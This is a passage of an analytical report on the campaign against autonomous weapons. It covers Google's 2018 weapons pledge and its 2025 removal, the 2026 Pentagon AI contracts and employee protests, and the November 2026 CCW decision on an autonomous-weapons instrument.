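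Gaber gave the outside groups more credit. More than 4,000 employees had signed the letter, he said, "but that alone was not enough". He credited a combination of workers, academics, students and outside organisations, including the campaign, ICRAC, the Tech Workers Coalition and Coworker.org. He also believed that the pressure had made Google publish its principles sooner. His testimony is useful because he helped organise the protest, but he was by his own description "a very low level" engineer, who may not have known what Google's executives discussed, and he was speaking as the campaign's guest.

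Google's employees probably had the most influence on the company. Greene's remark about the backlash could also refer to academics and campaigners, but only the employees could resign, and about a dozen had. The campaign usually gave them the main credit, and Wareham's introduction to the 2018 report attributes both Google's exit and its principles to the demands of tech workers. The campaign may have helped indirectly through ICRAC, whose academics backed both the employees and the campaign's demand for a treaty, but nobody outside Google can say how much difference that made.

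In 2025, Stop Killer Robots described these events more loosely, writing that its allies among Google's workers had "helped end Project Maven". These workers had helped end Google's contract, but the Pentagon continued the programme with another company.

### Google as an example to other companies

In early 2019 the campaign published a post called *Rise of the tech workers* to mark the Arms Control Association's choice of the 4,000 Google employees as its 2018 "Arms Control Person of the Year". In it, the campaign said other companies should "follow Google's example", stay out of fully autonomous weapons and support the negotiation of a ban treaty. Google had set an example by staying out of weapons, but not by supporting a treaty. The campaign also reported that Wareham had written to Jeff Bezos in 2018 with similar requests, and that Amazon had never replied.

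By then the campaign was putting more effort into reaching the people who worked at these companies. In January 2019 it hired Marta Kosmyna, a consultant in San Francisco, for outreach to technology workers. Laura Nolan, a tech worker from Dublin, spoke at its CCW briefing in November 2018 and at its first global meeting, in Berlin in March 2019.

Wareham told CCW delegates in August 2019 that a growing number of companies supported a ban, and that PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that had co-founded the campaign, would soon release a study of the industry (Human Rights Watch, 2019). PAX examined 50 companies in 12 countries. It asked whether each one was developing relevant technology, whether it worked on relevant military projects, and whether it had committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. In *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, PAX rated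 21 companies "high concern", including Amazon and Microsoft, and 22 "medium concern". It rated Google and six others "best practice".

The rating was based mainly on the weapons pledge and on what Google told PAX about enforcing it. Google said it had set up a formal review process and carried out more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals. This partly answered Wareham's question about safeguards, but the number of reviews does not show how many projects Google turned down, and the process was not the independent review that Eckersley had recommended.

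Google's rating also looks generous by PAX's own standard, which required a company to have "clearly committed to ensuring" that nobody would use its technology to develop or produce killer robots. Google's promises covered only its own conduct, and it had admitted in 2018 that it could "not control all downstream uses" of its technology. VisionLabs, a Russian firm that PAX also praised, told PAX that it prohibited military uses in its contracts and monitored what its partners built.

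PAX would defend the rating by arguing that the pledge put Google well ahead of its competitors. Klare (2019), in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, pointed out that without an international agreement, more of the burden of setting limits fell on company executives, and few of them had set any. But PAX's three questions did not cover support for a treaty, so Google could get the top rating without meeting the campaign's most important request. The British firm Animal Dynamics went further on this point in its reply to the survey. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* quotes its head, Alex Caccia, as saying that legislation against harmful uses of autonomy was "an urgent and necessary matter" for governments.

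## The response to Google dropping the pledge, 2025 and 2026

On 4 February 2025, Google published a new version of its AI Principles that dropped the weapons pledge and the promise not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. According to Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Google also abandoned its broader commitments not to deploy AI that causes "overall harm" or that contravenes international law and human rights. Google now wrote that its products would "align with" human rights, without explaining how. An outsider who learned of a project could have checked it against the old list of things Google would refuse to do, but it is much harder to show that a product fails to align with human rights.

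Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes them as writing that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". That is not an announcement that Google would make weapons, so the Human Rights Watch headline goes somewhat too far.

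The appeal to competition is in tension with the 2015 open letter Hassabis had signed, which opposed autonomous weapons mainly because of the danger of an arms race. Someone can fear an arms race and still not want to lose one that has already begun, but rivalry between states is also the usual reason for a treaty that restrains them all. Hassabis had also signed the July 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons as an individual, and Google could not cancel that promise by revising its principles.

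### The campaign's statement

Stop Killer Robots said Google's parent company, Alphabet, had "reneged" on its pledge. The word is a little strong, since Google had reserved the right to change its principles, though in 2018 it had also called them "concrete standards". The campaign warned of unintended escalation, breaches of the laws of war, hacking, and attacks for which nobody could be held accountable. It also expected more "automated harm" in policing and border control, which a weapons treaty would mostly not address.

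The campaign's examples of what was already happening came from Gaza, where the Israeli military had used systems called Lavender and Habsora. It correctly described these as decision support systems, which help people choose targets but do not carry out attacks. Whether a treaty based on meaningful human control would prohibit them depends on how carefully officers check each suggested target.

The campaign also wrote that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI "all withdrew similar policies" in 2024 so that American defence and intelligence agencies could use their AI. This is misleading for Anthropic, at least, which may have loosened its rules in 2024 but did not give them up. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company was still refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for surveillance of US citizens or for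 lethal strikes without human involvement.

The campaign's account of Google contains three smaller errors. It dated the reversal to 5 February, a day late. It also dated Wareham's letter to 2019, after Google had adopted the pledge, but Wareham wrote it about three months before the adoption. Finally, it wrongly claimed that tech workers helped end Project Maven. The project continued after Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Google's work, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Saying so would have helped the campaign's case for a law.

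The campaign called on political leaders to set up "international legal frameworks to regulate AI in weapons", but did not ask Google to restore the pledge. It also offered to support any tech workers who resisted Alphabet's decision.

### Whether to ask for the pledge back

In Amnesty International's *Global* (2025), researcher Matt Mahmoudi said Google must "urgently reverse" the changes and recommit to not selling systems that could enable serious human rights violations. He was worried about drones for "semi-automated signature strikes" and software that generates targets, so his concern extended to weapons that still involve a person. Amnesty also wanted binding regulation and warned that the "facade of self-regulation" must not distract from it.

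Like the campaign, Human Rights Watch concluded that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law. But it added that Google's workers had at least been able to cite the old principles when they objected to a project, however well or badly the company had followed them. This is a good reason to want the pledge back, even for someone who thinks only a treaty would be enough, because an employee who can cite a published company rule is in a stronger position than one who can only appeal to conscience.

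The campaign might have answered that Google had just shown its promises were unreliable, and that a restored pledge would make governments feel less need to act. Amnesty avoided the second problem by making both demands, as Wareham had done in 2018. The campaign could easily have done the same, especially as it was offering to help the workers who could no longer cite the pledge.

### The Pentagon's terms

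The campaign predicted that the decisions of Alphabet and the other companies would make militaries more likely to develop and deploy systems like Lavender and Habsora. It gave no date or amount, so the prediction was fairly hard to prove wrong. Google's military business did grow. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service based on Google's Gemini models, in December 2025, and that by March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents for unclassified work to a workforce of three million.

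The Pentagon was meanwhile pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Many tech workers admired the refusal, but the campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Bloomberg that Anthropic's standards were "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration". The campaign was already alarmed that Anthropic took part in AI-enabled military systems at all.

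The campaign responded less warmly to Anthropic's position than it had to Google's pledge in 2018, but Anthropic was offering less. Google had ruled out AI for weapons, whereas Anthropic objected only to lethal strikes without human involvement, a weaker standard than meaningful human control.

Google accepted the Pentagon's terms at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon access to its AI on classified networks through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the models. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Google and the Pentagon agreed, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or "autonomous weapons (including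 target selection)", and "should not be used for" either without "appropriate human oversight and control".

The words in brackets are encouraging from the campaign's point of view, because it counts selecting targets among the critical functions. Google and the Pentagon evidently recognised that a model could do harm by helping to select targets, even if it fired nothing. But the contract does not define "appropriate", and experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said the passage places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Common Dreams, citing The Information, reported that Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust the models' safety settings when the government asks. Even if Google had a veto, it would have trouble knowing when to use it, because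 the classified networks are cut off from the internet and the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks the models to do.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, compared Google's contract with OpenAI's in comments to Beatrice Nolan. He said OpenAI appeared to have obtained some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and Google had not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

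Google defended the agreement as ordinary. TechYes' *Google pentagon classified ai deal* (2026) reproduces a statement to The Information in which a spokesperson said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. Their agreements make it less likely that a refusal by Google would have deprived the Pentagon of AI, but they don't address the complaint that the limits in Google's contract are unenforceable.

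### Would the old pledge have mattered?

Google's pledge before the 2025 revision might not have prevented the agreement, because whether it applied depended on a technology's principal purpose, and Gemini is a general-purpose model that people mostly use for other things. Google had also become one of the suppliers under a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract in December 2022, while the pledge was still in force, according to The Next Web. However, a contract that contemplates target selection under human oversight would have been hard to reconcile with a promise not to "directly facilitate" injury, and Google's employees would have had a strong argument that the company would have had to answer.

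After dropping the pledge, Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that lets commanders steer swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It had already advanced in the contest when it notified the government on 11 February 2026. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but The Next Web, citing records seen by Bloomberg, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google therefore still seems to have had some limit on weapons work a year after removing the published one. The public learned of the withdrawal only in late April and does not know what rule the reviewers applied, so nobody outside Google can hold the company to that rule.

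The evidence for the campaign's wider prediction is stronger than the evidence for Google's part in it. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which a group of organisations and individuals issued in June, cites an NBC investigation that found Claude and the Maven Smart System supporting US and Israeli attacks on Iran. If that is right, AI was helping with attacks much as the campaign had feared. But Claude comes from the company that had kept some of its restrictions, and Google had left Maven seven years earlier. Military use would probably have grown whatever Google did with its principles.

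The agreement also did not put Gemini in an autonomous weapon. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Beatrice Nolan that such models were still too slow and too large to run on a drone. The researcher worried that contracts like this one would set the terms for more capable systems and be hard to tighten later.

### The employees' second protest

More than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter urging Sundar Pichai to refuse the deal. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. They argued that the only way to be sure Google was not associated with such harms was to "reject any classified workloads", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, because otherwise the company would not know of misuse or be able to stop it.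 Amr Gaber had made a similar point to diplomats in 2018.

The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, a quarter of what the Maven letter had gathered. Google did not concede, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven and spoken at a campaign briefing in 2018, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining position. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for employees to organise. In 2025 the campaign had cited tech workers' "history of successfully opposing" unethical uses of technology, but many of the conditions that had made the 2018 protest succeed were gone.

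Some employees resigned. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to stop the deal and wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract language. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner criticised Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support killer robots. Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, but Turner did not think Dean had used his influence against Google's agreement. Whether Dean broke the pledge depends on what counts as support, since leading work on a general-purpose model that the Pentagon might use for autonomous weapons is much less direct than helping to build the weapons.

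Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October 2026. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori cited Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, and a fear of helping to build technology that makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". Liguori's objections, like those of many Maven protesters, were not limited to autonomous weapons.

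The signatories of the June joint statement also went further than the campaign's standard by asking states to stop using AI in targeting altogether. They held that meaningful human control of AI targeting tools was not possible in the tools' current form, and that putting a "human in the loop" would not fix this. If they are right, a treaty requiring meaningful human control would have to prohibit software that several armies already use, and governments would be even less willing to sign it.

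### The treaty demand in 2026

By 2026 the campaign, now a coalition of more than 270 groups, usually asked for a "legally binding instrument" rather than the ban it had once asked for. The newer phrase allows for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts others, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres was also urging. PAX's *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death* still referred to an international ban on weapons without meaningful human control, and cited the American dispute over AI contracts as evidence that states needed to agree on one.

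In Geneva, the CCW's expert group had produced a draft known as the rolling text. On 4 March the campaign's Lauren Barnard told delegates that they should negotiate it into binding law. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), Barnard proposed deleting the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from one part of the draft. The phrase implied that the measures listed there were not legal duties, which the campaign wanted them to become.

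The group finished its three-year mandate in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the group's final report as "significantly watered down", though a record number of states now supported negotiations. The CCW's review conference was due to make the next decision in November, and the campaign's slogan for it was "Nothing less than negotiations".

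The campaign had also found a possible way around the consensus practice. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained in an August briefing that Article 8 of the convention allows any member to propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks all members for their views, and if a majority of at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference must follow. The conference would be open to states outside the CCW. Opponents could not prevent it from starting, but they could refuse to join any resulting treaty.

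Most states may have supported a binding instrument. The campaign counted 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Midway through the November conference, it published a count of 98 in favour in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Both figures are far higher than the 26 states that wanted a ban in April 2018, but the comparison overstates the campaign's progress, because a state can support a binding instrument without wanting to prohibit very much. The number of opponents had hardly changed. The campaign's largest figure, 163 states, reported in Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*, is for a UN General Assembly committee's resolution of 29 October. That resolution expressed concern about autonomous weapons, which is easier to support than a treaty.

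### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the review conference, 16 November, in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates had to hold the whole week's talks informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reported that two EU diplomats also named the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules. Germany wanted an "international instrument" but not a binding protocol, so Wareham had been right in 2018 not to count it as a supporter of a ban.

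Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Over 2027 and 2028, an expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons and report back. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the word "negotiate" was missing and that Russia had insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The decision does not mention legal force, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the resulting rules could be binding or optional. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted more but softened their positions in the last hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

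The decision gives the campaign an agreed task and a date for the talks, which had neither in 2018. It contains little else that the campaign wanted. The campaign had hoped for a finished treaty by 2019, and a single state can still block the result in 2028. Van Rooijen said delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

The Future of Life Institute wanted to move the issue out of the CCW, and subtitled its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) "We must take the issue elsewhere". Rauf thought the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to negotiate outside the CCW, as Norway and its partners had done over cluster munitions, but expected their choice to depend on the results of the next two years of talks.
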